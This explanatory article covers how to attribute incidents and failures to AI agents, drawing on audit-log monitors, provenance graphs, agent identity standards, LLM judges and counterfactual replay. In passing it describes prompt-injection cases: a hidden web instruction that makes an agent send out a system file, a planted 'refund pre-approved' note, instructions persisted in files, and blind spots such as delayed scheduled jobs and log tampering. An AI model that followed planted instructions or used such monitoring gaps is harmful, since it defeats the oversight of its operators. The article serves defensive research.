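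Real agents work in bursts rather than at random moments. At the same average rate, bursts leave more windows empty, so the formula overstates the chance of a coincidence if incidents are spread evenly over time. It can understate the chance if busy hours bring both more agent activity and more failures, which is another case of confounding. An investigator can avoid the formula by sampling many ordinary moments from the agent's log and counting how many had an action in the preceding five minutes. The investigator can do the same with real incidents by shifting one log in time relative to the other.

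A shorter window helps if few events fall inside it. With a half-second window, an agent that acts once a minute has only a 0.8% chance of a coincidental match. If the harm always follows that quickly, a match would raise a 10% suspicion that the agent caused it to 93%. But a single action can set off thousands of operating-system events. *ProPatrol* (Milajerdi et al., 2018) puts the usual output of audit logs at 5,000 to 500,000 records a minute. That is about 40 to 4,000 records every half second, almost all of which would have occurred whatever the agent did.

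### What AgentSight's signals can show

AgentSight, a monitoring tool that Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, introduced in August 2025, uses a short window together with other evidence. It relies on eBPF, a facility that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the core of an operating system. It joins model messages to system events in four steps:

1. It copies the agent's conversation with the model at the point where the encryption library handles it in readable form.
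2. It tracks every process the agent starts, and every process those start in turn, and discards events from all other processes.
3. It links the remaining events to model replies by three signals: process lineage, a delay of at most 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and a match between text in the reply (such as a file name or web address) and the details of the event.
4. It gives the linked record to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst, and returns that model's explanation and confidence score.

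The three signals differ greatly in what they can show, so Zheng and colleagues claim too much when they write that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships" between what the agent intended and what the system did.

Process lineage is the most reliable of the ways audit logs tie events to an agent. The operating system records which process started which, so if a process descends from the agent, the agent's software did start it, directly or through other processes. But the agent may have sent the model dozens of messages by then, and lineage doesn't identify which one led to the process.

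Timing is meant to narrow that down, and the filter in step 2 helps a great deal. Suppose the whole machine produces 50 file events a second and the agent's own processes produce one. Without the filter, some file event would almost certainly follow any reply within half a second. With it, the chance of a coincidental match falls to 39%. The filter helps less when the agent compiles a large program and its own processes produce 50 events a second. It also cannot separate agents that run under the same parent program. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, six coding agents worked as a team and left 3,153 events even after AgentSight had merged related ones.

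A text match is stronger evidence when the text is rare. If a reply contains a long random file name and a process opens that file 200 milliseconds later, coincidence is very unlikely. A match on "README.md" is much weaker evidence, because coding agents and their tools open files with that name all the time.

The second model adds no observations of the system. It may identify actions that make no sense given the task, which is useful for detecting attacks. It may also draw too strong a conclusion from a suggestive sequence of events, as the models that Mai and colleagues tested did.

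Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases. In one, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. The tool merged 521 events into 37, and the second model correctly identified them as an attack. This shows the combined record can be useful, but the researchers didn't measure how many of its links were correct. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%.

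In the case of the company's server, even a perfect link from a reply to a system event would prove only that the model's reply at 14:00 led to the change in the file, not that the change brought down the payment service at 14:04.

### Following an effect through a file

AgentSight's short window also causes the opposite error. An agent might write a script and schedule it to run an hour later, after the agent has finished. The system's scheduler, which runs the script, is not a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight discards its events. Even if AgentSight kept them, it would not link them to the agent, because the delay is thousands of times longer than the window. The script's effects would appear to come from the system itself, or from whichever agent was active at the time.

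Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, presented a tool in October 2026 that drops the time window and attaches labels to things instead. Each independent request to the model receives a number, and the tool passes that number on at certain points:

- A process that the agent starts inherits the label.
- A file that a labelled process writes to receives the label.
- A process that later opens or runs the file picks the label up.
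- Network connections carry labels in the same way.

In a test of the scheduled-job case, the script still had its label when the scheduler opened it. The label then passed to the new process and its network connection, so AgentLoupe could trace the connection back to the original request. In a second test, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a file, and a later session read the file and followed the instruction. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through that file.

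The labels make the tool somewhat slower. The table shows how much longer three tasks took with each tool, averaged over five runs on the same machine.

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | +4.5% | +4.5% |
| Writing code | +2.5% | +8.0% |
| Compiling a program | +1.7% | +7.7% |

Bao and colleagues call the resulting association "definitive", but concede that nobody has measured how often the labels create false links or miss real ones. A label records contact but doesn't show that the agent influenced the process. For example, a backup program opens every file on the machine, including those the agent wrote, so it picks up the agent's label even though the agent's text doesn't affect what the program does. If the backup then fails because it runs out of disk space, the label on the failed process points to the agent.

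Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built a similar tool with slightly stricter rules for files. A process must receive data from a labelled file, not just open it. Their test also showed that a log of declared calls can miss part of a chain of events. An agent's script wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program on the same machine then read. Agent-Warden recovered the whole chain, but the records of Langfuse, a tool that logs events inside an agent's own software, didn't extend beyond that software. Langfuse could have followed the chain only if the unrelated program had passed on a shared identifier.

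Agent-Warden recovered this chain in all 30 runs of each set-up, but Cui and colleagues had designed the chain themselves, so the result is weak evidence about false links in ordinary use. When a labelled process ends, the tool passes its label to the parent process, even if the parent used nothing the process produced. Cui and colleagues accept the false links this creates to avoid losing track of short-lived helper processes. They also report that the tool can miss real links, because it doesn't capture some faster methods of reading and writing files, and its file labels disappear when the machine restarts or runs short of memory.

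### When everything is connected

Security researchers ran into the problem of spreading labels long before anyone used language-model agents. They build provenance graphs, which show which process read, wrote or started what, and trace them backwards from a sign of an attack to the point of entry. To be cautious, they usually assume that everything a process writes may depend on anything it has already read.

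This rule does little harm when a program runs briefly, but it can create many false links when a server handles 100 requests in turn and writes one reply to each. The first reply could depend on one request, the second on two and the last on 100, which makes 5,050 possible links. If each reply depends only on its own request, 4,950 of those links (98%) are false. Researchers call this problem dependency explosion, or dependence explosion.

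*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a user who kept an email program and a web browser open for 29 minutes, clicked a link in a fraudulent email and downloaded a malicious program. An administrator who traced the file back through the audit log would learn that it came from the browser, but the browser had 225 network connections, and only one of them was responsible for the download.

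Picking the connection closest in time to the download would have wrongly identified Google as the source. The browser handled several tabs at once and queued requests to save files, so it wrote the file some time after the malicious page had sent it. In between, 21 unrelated connections were active. The nearest event would therefore be the wrong one even if every timestamp were correct. Lee and colleagues also applied an earlier method that cuts the log into segments at each network read. It reduced the graph from 354 links to 145 but lost the path to the email responsible.

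Long-running programs mostly repeat a loop that waits for an event, such as a click or a request, and then handles it. All 94 programs the researchers examined had this structure. Their own remedy was to treat each pass through the loop as a separate unit and record when one unit handed work to another. This shrank the graph to 23 links, which still led to the right email.

AgentLoupe follows a similar principle by starting a new label with each independent request to the model. Content loaded in one browser tab seldom affects another, but a language model's earlier messages and tool results often stay in its context, where any of them can influence its next action. A cautious rule that connects an agent's current action to a page it read an hour ago may therefore be right. AgentLoupe cross-references the old and new labels so that the investigator can judge whether the earlier material mattered.

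Another remedy takes timing into account again. *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* (Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, 2020) gradually reduces suspicion of an ordinary program after it reads doubtful data, because a program taken over by an attacker is expected to misbehave soon afterwards. Suspicion also weakens each time it passes through a file, but neither reduction applies to programs already under suspicion. In tests on staged attacks, this made the graphs 35 times smaller and cut false alarms by more than a factor of ten, without losing any significant part of an attack. However, the method relies on misbehavior following soon after takeover, and an attacker who can wait may exploit that. AgentLoupe also lets its users make labels expire, and an expiry time shorter than the delay of a scheduled job would bring back the blind spot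 that the labels were meant to remove.

People need these graphs pruned because they cannot read them in full. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that a graph can exceed a million links, while technical managers in a survey wanted about 10 to 100. *SherAgent* (2026), which uses a language model to refine searches of audit logs, found that existing tools still kept large numbers of irrelevant events. If a method cuts a million links to 50 and its ranking favours events by agents, the remaining links will overrepresent those events.

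### One account, two users

Many people let an agent work under their own login, so the account entry can point to the wrong actor, even though it may look like the most reliable of the four because it contains a name. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article by two staff members of the US standards agency, describes people handing their personal and work credentials to agents as a common pattern. It adds that agents on a personal computer often run under the owner's account. In both cases, the log contains the owner's name whether the owner or the agent acted.

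When an agent and its owner share an account, attributing an event to whichever of them performs more operations is unreliable. Suppose the agent performs 95% of the operations, and one day somebody deletes a database. If one in 1,000 of the agent's operations is a deletion, compared with one in ten of the owner's, then for every 100,000 operations on the account the agent makes 95 deletions and the owner makes 500. The chance that the agent deleted the database is 16%, not 95%. If the rates were reversed, the agent would almost certainly have deleted it. An investigator would need these rates but can't work them out, because nobody can count deletions separately for two users with one name.

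Timing does little to distinguish two actors who are active at the same time. In an exercise that Hossain and colleagues describe, an attacker used a stolen login to encrypt a user's files while the real user was logged in under the same name. The user's routine backup began immediately after the attack and read the same files. A search forward from the attacker's program produced a graph with tens of thousands of items, and an earlier pruning method still left more than 3,000.

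According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, services often record an agent's request as if the user had made it. The paper recommends delegated credentials, in which a signed token identifies the user who gave permission and names the agent using that permission in a separate "act" field. A service that checks the token can then log both the user and the agent.

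In an industry survey cited by *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. The paper infers that accountability may be missing in about three-quarters of deployments. The survey figure doesn't support that, because an organisation that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments also falls outside the 28%.

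### Wrong clocks and missing entries

All of these calculations depend on the recorded times being correct. If the payment service runs on a separate machine whose clock is six minutes fast, the failure logged at 14:04 happened at 13:58, two minutes before the agent's edit, so the edit cannot have caused it. A slow clock can make a real effect appear to come before its cause. AgentSight avoids this problem as long as it compares events on one machine, but an incident that involves several services usually involves more than one machine.

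Allowing for clock error makes coincidental matches more likely. Suppose an agent's processes produce one event a second on average, at random, and the investigator accepts any event up to half a second after a model reply as a match. Coincidence alone will produce a match 39% of the time. If the two clocks may differ by two seconds in either direction, the investigator has to search from two seconds before the reply to two and a half seconds after it, which raises the chance of a coincidental match to 98.9%.

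Missing entries cause a bias that is easier to overlook: they shift blame onto whoever has the most complete log. Suppose an agent caused ten of 20 failures and human administrators caused the other ten. The company logs everything the agent does but only half of what the administrators do. Even if an investigator correctly explains every failure whose cause is in the log, five remain unexplained. An agent that acts once a minute will almost certainly have done something in the five minutes before each of them. An investigator who accepts the nearest recorded action as the cause will therefore blame the agent for 15 failures instead of ten.

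*SherAgent* notes that organisations often have to delete old logs because of the volume of data, which matters most for effects that take weeks to appear. Someone may also tamper with a log by removing entries. The OpenClaw study treats a tool call that appears in the system's logs but not in the session transcript as a possible sign of tampering. The checklist for agent systems proposed in *Auditable Agents* (2026) covers what happens when logs are missing or have become detached from the system they describe.

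### Putting the agent's name in the log

Standards bodies began to work on these gaps in 2026, though most of the results are still drafts. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) describes a possible project for NIST's cybersecurity centre. The project would show organisations how to distinguish agents from people, link each action to the agent that took it, and connect that agent to a specific user. Booth and colleagues also asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a form that nobody can secretly alter.

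The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans to eventually publish a practical guide. So far, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), summarizes the comments and invites more.

Several proposals have also gone to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. In March, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a common log format with required fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to discuss how to trace agents that act for users across several services. A related IETF draft calls for records that link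 intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. These are individual submissions, not adopted standards.

A common log format would remove much of the guesswork about who acted. A field for intent is less promising if the agent fills it in, because the agent may be wrong about its own reasons. Even a secure name in the log identifies only the agent that took an action, and the effects of that action have to be established separately.

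*Agent Authenticator* (November 2026) describes a design that goes further towards records that don't depend on the agent's honesty. Every request that needs a credential passes through a separate component, which signs it and notes which agent acted, on whose behalf, on what target and with what result. Each record includes a code computed from the one before, which makes later changes detectable. A regular signal shows when the component was switched off, so an investigator would know that entries might be missing.

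The protection covers only actions that need a credential. An agent can edit a file on its own machine without one, and the design marks the log entries for such edits as reported by the agent's own software. The 14:00 change to the company's configuration file would probably be marked this way.

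## Why do readers of transcripts blame the wrong step?

A log can show which agent took each action without showing which action went wrong, so someone has to read the transcript and decide. Engineers often give this job to a language model, called a judge, which reads the transcript of a failed run to identify the step that caused the failure.

The usual test for such judges is Who&When (Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. For each run, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected alone, would have made the run succeed. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 runs, and people designed the team in the other 58. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs averaged nine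 steps for the algorithm-built teams and 29 for the hand-built one.

In all-at-once prompting, a judge receives the whole transcript of a run and names an agent and a step to blame. In step-by-step prompting, it reads the run one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers decisive. In binary search, it decides which half of the run contains the error, then splits that half again. In the 2025 tests, judges using the best methods named the right agent a little over half the time, but the right step only about 14% of the time.

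### The refund and the decision behind it

Suppose a team of agents handles refund requests for a shop, and one run ends with the shop paying £400 it didn't owe.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Records | Opens the order history, where someone has planted the note "refund pre-approved" |
| 4 | Policy | Believes the note and approves the refund |
| 5 | Payments | Sends £400 |
| 6 | Reply | Tells the customer that the money is on its way |

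A judge that looks for the harm will find it at step 5, where the money leaves. Correcting either step 4 or step 5 would have prevented the loss, but step 4 is the decisive step because it comes first. The records agent isn't blamed because opening the order history was its job. Whoever planted the note isn't blamed either, because these benchmarks consider only the agents' own actions. Identifying the decisive step shows an engineer where to repair the team, but it doesn't identify every cause.

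Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, found signs of this error in Who&When. The agents that judges most often blamed wrongly included the "verification expert" in the algorithm-built teams and the web-browsing agent in the hand-built team. Xia and colleagues point out that such agents tend to work late in a run, where earlier mistakes first become visible, and that longer runs make the bias worse. But these agents were also among the most common true sources of failure. A judge that blamed the agents that most often cause failures would produce the same list, so the list alone doesn't prove that judges blame these agents because mistakes become visible in their steps.

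Judges can also err in the other direction. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), a GPT-4o judge tended to name an early mistake when the benchmark's label was the point near the end where the agent gave up. Whether the judge was wrong depends on how one defines the decisive step.

### A counterfactual that nobody runs

The decisive step is defined by a but-for test. To apply it to step 4, one would correct that step, let the team continue and see whether the £400 stayed in the account, but most judges only read the transcript.

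AgentLocate, a system that Xia and colleagues introduced in July 2026, uses a judge to propose which agent and step to blame. Three evaluators, each given that proposal and a differently worded prompt, then reread the run and give their own answer, their reasons and a confidence between 0 and 1. The system adds up the confidence for each answer and picks the highest total. If one evaluator names step 5 with confidence 0.9 and the others name step 4 with 0.6 and 0.5, step 4 wins by 1.1 to 0.9. The system then trains the judge on this feedback.

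On the algorithm-built teams, this method raised accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 19.0% to 38.1% for a small open model and from 11.9% to 31.0% for GPT-4o, compared with all-at-once prompting. All the scores are multiples of 1/42, so the small model probably got 16 runs right instead of 8. The evaluators use the same underlying model as the judge and see the judge's answer first, so three votes for step 5 may all reflect the same mistake.

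Xia and colleagues say their judge "approximates this criterion by reasoning over the logged trajectory" instead of carrying out the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp name two other recent methods that do the same. The transcript contains only what happened, so to know that a better decision at step 4 would have saved the money, the judge must predict what the payments agent would have done next. That agent might have read the planted note itself and paid anyway.

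Naagarajan and Streif ran such a test on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, where success depends only on the final state of a database. After each step of a failed run, they checked whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the right state, and looked for the agent's earliest change that made this impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change. In the rest, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a human while the goal was still achievable, and the label was placed by convention at the point where it gave up.

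That convention makes high scores easy to get. On three of their test sets, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. On failures with a verified decisive step, such rules did little better than chance. A judge built on another model, Mistral-Small-24B, scored 41% on the set where the rule scored 88%. Its score rose to 85% when the researchers told it that giving up counted as the decisive step, so most of its apparent errors came from a different definition of "decisive".

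Their test also differs slightly from Who&When in that it finds the point of no return rather than the decisive step. In the refund run, the point of no return is step 5, because approving the refund at step 4 does not yet change the accounts. An engineer would look at step 5 to decide where to add a confirmation screen, but at step 4 to find out why the team believed the note.

Many failures have no single step to blame under any definition. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, another collection of annotated runs, 81% of 143 runs contain more than one marked error, with an average of four. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that language models do poorly largely because benchmarks assume one root cause. This can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy also varies widely between models and methods tested on the same labels.

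### Where accuracy stands now

The largest benchmark with tested labels is *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), published in July. It contains 12,326 failed runs, which according to *CatchBench* (2026) cover tasks with text, images and video. To make each one, the researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to some step, inserted an error there and let the agents continue to failure. The original run shows that the agents could succeed without the error, which makes the label much more reliable than a reader's opinion. The label may still be wrong, because agents choose partly at random and a run may fail after the insertion for an unrelated reason.

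*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on both benchmarks in October. The table shows how often each method named the right step. The Who&When Pro results come from 1,251 text-only runs.

| Method | Who&When, algorithm-built | Who&When, hand-built | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all at once | 27.4% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
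| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, step by step | 29.8% | 21.3% | 62.2% |
| CHIEF, using DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.8% | 24.1% | not tested |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

Part of the jump from 14% to 64% comes from the runs in Who&When Pro having fewer steps to choose from, so that even a random guess is right a quarter of the time. To correct for this, one can measure how much of the gap between chance and a perfect score a method closes. When GPT-5.6 Luna goes through a run step by step, it closes 51% of the gap on Who&When Pro, compared with 19% and 14% on the two parts of Who&When. When it reads the whole run at once, it closes only 10% on Who&When Pro, slightly less than on the older Who&When.

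Reading step by step probably helps so much there because of how the runs were made. Everything before the inserted error comes from a run that succeeded, so the first serious mistake the judge finds is usually the inserted one. In runs that fail naturally, agents also make small errors and repair them, so a judge that stops at the first error will often stop too soon.

ReCast feeds the transcript through a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, and uses a small trained network to rank the steps by the model's internal activity rather than its written output. For Who&When Pro, Jin and colleagues trained this network on other runs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned what an inserted error looks like. For Who&When, they trained it on a separate collection, so the 33–45% result there is a better guide to how it would do on an unfamiliar system.

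Larger models may do as well with simple prompting. Zheng, Wu and colleagues report 52.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra on algorithm-built teams and 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the hand-built one. Their scores are multiples of 1/63 and 1/28 respectively, so 39.3% probably means 11 of 28 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 58%. On the hand-built team, every commercial model scored at least 25%, while no small open model got above 11% with the same prompting. That gap seems larger than the modest advantage they conclude the large commercial models have.

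Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to identify the decisive step in a run from a model's internal activity. Their main finding was that a probe on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right in 47.6% of runs by algorithm-built teams, compared with 14.3% for the best of three ways of prompting the same model. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. But the probe was trained on labelled examples that the prompted model was not given, so it could have learned patterns specific to the benchmark, such as where in a run the labelled step tends to fall or which kinds of message annotators blame. A probe on a model with half a billion parameters reached 36.5%, which makes it more likely that part of what the probe detects is simple.

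A method's score should therefore be compared with the scores of simple rules that ignore the transcript's content. On the hand-built team, Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step is right 12% of the time, which is higher than the best result in the original Who&When paper (8.8%). On algorithm-built teams, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, while one published method that they re-ran scored 15.1%. The best published result they found for those teams was 51.6%, so some methods clearly extract information from the transcript.

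### What causal graphs add

Several methods from 2026 have the judge map how the steps depend on one another, to make its reading more disciplined. CHIEF builds a layered causal graph from the log, then works backwards through it using counterfactual reasoning. The fairest comparison in Jin and colleagues' table is with step-by-step prompting of the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. CHIEF was ten points more accurate on algorithm-built teams but only three points more accurate on the hand-built team, a difference of fewer than two runs out of 58. On a third benchmark, TraceElephant, it gained 14 points with one agent system and none with another.

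*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims at what it calls shallow attribution, in which a judge seizes on a visible but harmless slip, such as a badly formatted reply that a later step puts right. It works as follows:

1. A language model lists everything that looks slightly wrong.
2. It draws an arrow from one step to a later one only if it judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
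3. It proposes a decisive step from this graph.
4. It writes a corrected version of the run, joins the corrected opening to the rest of the original at different points, and estimates how the outcome would change.

Wang and colleagues report step-level accuracy gains of up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods, across six models. Although their notation includes do(), they get every answer from a language model and never rerun an agent. Their rule for drawing arrows also has the same problem with overdetermination as the but-for test. If two agents each passed on the same false price, a judge that applied the rule correctly would draw no arrow from either mistake.

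These methods should help most with long runs. Wang and colleagues cite results from the Who&When paper in which the judges' accuracy falls from about 15% on runs of ten steps to almost zero on runs of nearly 100. Random guessing would score 10% on ten steps and 1% on 100, so the judges barely beat guessing even on the short runs.

Replay can also improve judges that only read transcripts. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on failures labelled by replaying runs with changes and by inserting faults. It reports beating much larger models by up to 18.18% on Who&When. Jin and colleagues quote its result on the algorithm-built teams as 37.3%, but it never exceeded 12% on those teams in Xia and colleagues' comparison. The two papers used different models and test runs, but the gap is still wide enough that one should put little trust in a single published score.

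### The same label in runs that succeeded

Researchers also use transcripts to explain failures in general, by collecting failed runs, having people or a model label what went wrong in each, and reporting the most common labels as the main causes. MAST, a widely used scheme from 2025, divides failures into 14 types this way. One type is failing to verify a result, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp quote a remark from MAST that such lapses "appear frequently even in successful runs".

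The remark matters because a label in a failed run is like an agent's activity just before an error. Suppose a company has 200 runs, and half of them failed.

| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent skipped a check | 60 | 55 |
| Agent made the check | 40 | 45 |

An analyst who reads only the failures finds a skipped check in 60% of them and may well call it the leading cause. Across all runs, however, 52% of those with a skipped check failed, compared with 47% of the others, so the contingency ΔP is only five percentage points. Even that difference may come from a confounder, because hard tasks can lead to both skipped checks and failures.

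A small ΔP doesn't rule out the skipped check as the cause of a particular failure. Skipping a check can do harm only when there is an error to catch, so the analyst needs to compare runs that contained the same error, some with the check and some without.

Judges that see only failures during development may also lose the ability to recognise success. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-Small-24B whether each of 660 customer-service runs had failed. It labelled 99% of the runs as failures, although 64 had succeeded. The probabilities it gave also ranked the failed runs no higher than the successful ones.

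Some newer methods compare failed runs with successful ones. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on runs verified as successful, then passes only the steps that depart from this normal pattern to a language-model judge. ReCast likewise measures how far each step lies from the average step of a successful run. When Jin and colleagues removed that measurement, accuracy on Who&When fell by 1.5 points, about as much as it varied between training runs. Knowing what is normal can rule out harmless oddities, but an unusual step didn't necessarily cause the failure.

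### The ActBench check

Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into the same problem on a larger scale when they tried to find out which route attackers should use to slip harmful instructions to an agent. ActBench, a safety benchmark, has 300 test cases, each in a harmless and an attacked version, and 24,000 recorded runs. In 266 cases, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could tell whether the planted material arrived in a reply from an online service, as in the refund example, or through local files, the agent's memory or its tool descriptions.

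Of the 9,199 successful attacks in these cases, 84.9% came through service replies, but 84.6% of the test cases used that route. The high share of successes is therefore not enough to show that agents are far too trusting of online services.

| | Service replies | Local sources |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 225 | 41 |
| Attacked runs | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Successful attacks | 7,810 | 1,389 |
| Success rate | 57.9% | 56.5% |
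| Runs in which the agent's first contact with the attack could be found | 96.7% | 69.3% |
| Success rate in those runs | 58.5% | 65.8% |

Attacks succeeded about equally often through service replies and through local sources. After Pakhomov and Nijkamp adjusted for the kind of harm and the method of attack, the odds of success through service replies were 1.15 times the odds through local sources, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 2.02. The data are therefore consistent with service replies doubling an attacker's odds or cutting them by more than a third, so they don't show that the route is unimportant.

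The adjustment relied on little data. Only one method of attack appeared with both routes, in 195 cases with service replies and 12 with local sources, so the comparison depends heavily on those 12. The cases also differed in other ways. In harmless versions, with the attack absent, agents failed 13.5% of the service cases and 8.8% of the local ones.

Counting only the runs where the agent demonstrably encountered the planted text makes local sources look more dangerous, but this apparent reversal may come from which runs were easy to trace. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not find the first contact in almost a third of the local runs, and 35% of those untraced runs still ended in a successful attack. Before looking at any outcomes, they had decided that they needed to find the first contact in at least 70% of runs for each route. The local runs fell 17 short, so the researchers declared the measurement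 unusable.

### When reading is still worth it

Reading a transcript takes little time or money. On the hand-built team in Who&When, Xia and colleagues needed 315 seconds and 15 cents to train and apply AgentLocate, compared with 6,752 seconds and $3.20 for AgenTracer. Reading also works when nobody can restore the run, such as after a payment has gone out or a website has changed. Some runs contain direct evidence, such as an error message that names the faulty file, which a reader can use without any theory of causation.

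A reader can also suggest which steps to test. On the part of TraceElephant with the shorter runs, ReCast ranked the labelled step first in only 36% of cases but placed it among its top five in 78%. Five steps are a large share of a short run, and choosing them at random would have caught the right one up to about 60% of the time, so the list is useful but less impressive than the 78% suggests. Such a list would save more work on long runs. If a judge narrows a run of 60 steps to five, an engineer who can re-run the agent has five corrections to try, although the judge has not established which step was decisive.

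## How can re-running an agent show which step mattered?

An engineer who suspects a few steps can correct one of them, run the agent again and see whether it succeeds. But agents choose partly at random, so a second run may succeed without any correction. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Repair or Resample?*, using 536 failed web tasks from three systems of cooperating agents. Restarting each task up to three times, without any correction, produced a success in 6.9% of cases. When the researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 39 of them failed at least once.

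Some reruns succeeded even though nothing had been repaired. In one task, the agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They never found the weather records, but on a rerun they guessed 30% from general patterns, and the grader accepted it.

A fair test therefore has to keep everything before the suspect step the same, change that step, and re-run the agent from there enough times to distinguish the effect of the change from chance.

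### Redrawing one decision

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that does this for a single failed run. The tool treats the run as a structural causal model in which the language model's choice at each step is partly random. To test step k, it branches the run there, as some training methods do to assign credit. It keeps every earlier action and gives the model exactly the instructions, tool descriptions and messages it had at step k. The model then chooses again and continues to the end. The tool repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run, giving a confidence interval.

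Redrawing is the mildest of the tool's five interventions because it changes only the draw. The other four are forcing a particular action, replacing a tool call's result, editing the messages the model sees, and switching to a different model for the rest of the run.

Take the shop that paid a refund of £400 it didn't owe. Suppose the policy agent believes the planted note about 60% of the time, and the payments agent pays whatever the policy agent approves. Fifty new runs from each step might look like this:

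| Redrawn from | Runs that pay the £400 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3, open the order history | 29 of 50 | 44–71% |
| Step 4, approve the refund | 31 of 50 | 48–74% |
| Step 5, send the money | 50 of 50 | 93–100% |
| Step 6, reply to the customer | 50 of 50 | 93–100% |

Step 3 seems to matter as much as step 4, even if the records agent opens the same order history every time. This is because re-running from step 3 also redraws step 4, which gives the policy agent another chance to doubt the note. Any irrelevant step before the real decision will show the same effect, so the size of the effect alone can't distinguish an irrelevant step from the real decision.

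Shah's remedy is to choose the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment. In the table, it is step 4, the last step at which the agents could still save the run by deciding again.

The rule has a weakness, because whether an effect counts as clear depends on the number of runs. Suppose the payments agent has a 2% chance of questioning an approval. Fifty runs from step 5 will produce about one rescue, which is too few to rule out an effect of zero. A thousand runs will produce about 20, and the verdict will change to step 5 even though the agents are the same. An engineer can prevent this by deciding in advance how large an effect must be to count.

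Redrawing also can't identify which step mattered if the agent makes the same mistake every time. If the policy agent always believes the note, it will pay the £400 in all 50 runs from every step. The engineer then needs another of the five interventions, such as removing the note from the order history.

The rule can therefore disagree with the usual definition of the decisive step, which Xia and colleagues formalise with an imaginary oracle that supplies the ideal action at each step. Suppose a worker skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. On their definition, the decisive step is step 5, the earlier of the two mistakes. Shah's rule picks the point of commitment, the last step at which this particular worker still had a real chance of acting differently. That could be any step up to 40, depending on how late the worker might still think of reading the policy.

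### Failures that need two mistakes

Suppose the shop pays wrongly only if the policy agent approves a bad refund and the payments agent skips its check. Each mistake independently has a probability of 0.3, and both happened in the run under investigation. The table gives the chance of failure when we hold some of the mistakes fixed and redraw the rest. The last column covers a system in which either mistake alone causes a wrong payment.

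| Mistakes held in place | Failure needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.3 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.51 |

When the failure needs both mistakes, making both raises its probability from 0.09 to 1, a total effect of 0.91. If we redraw one step and hold the other, the probability falls from 1 to 0.3, so each step has an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, more than the total effect, because the harm the steps did together is counted in full for each. Choosing the latest step with a clear effect doesn't help here, since it leaves out the earlier mistake.

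The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, shares out the 0.91. We put the mistakes back one at a time and note how much each adds. Whichever comes first raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, adding 0.21. The other raises it from 0.3 to 1, adding 0.7. Each mistake comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets the average:

(0.21 + 0.7)/2 = 0.455

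Shah tested the tool on an artificial model with this structure and a third step that did nothing. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and roughly zero for the third step, with a total of 0.909.

The same calculation works for overdetermined outages, where the but-for test fails. When either mistake alone is enough to cause the outage, removing only one has no effect, but each mistake's Shapley value is (0.49 + 0)/2 = 0.245.

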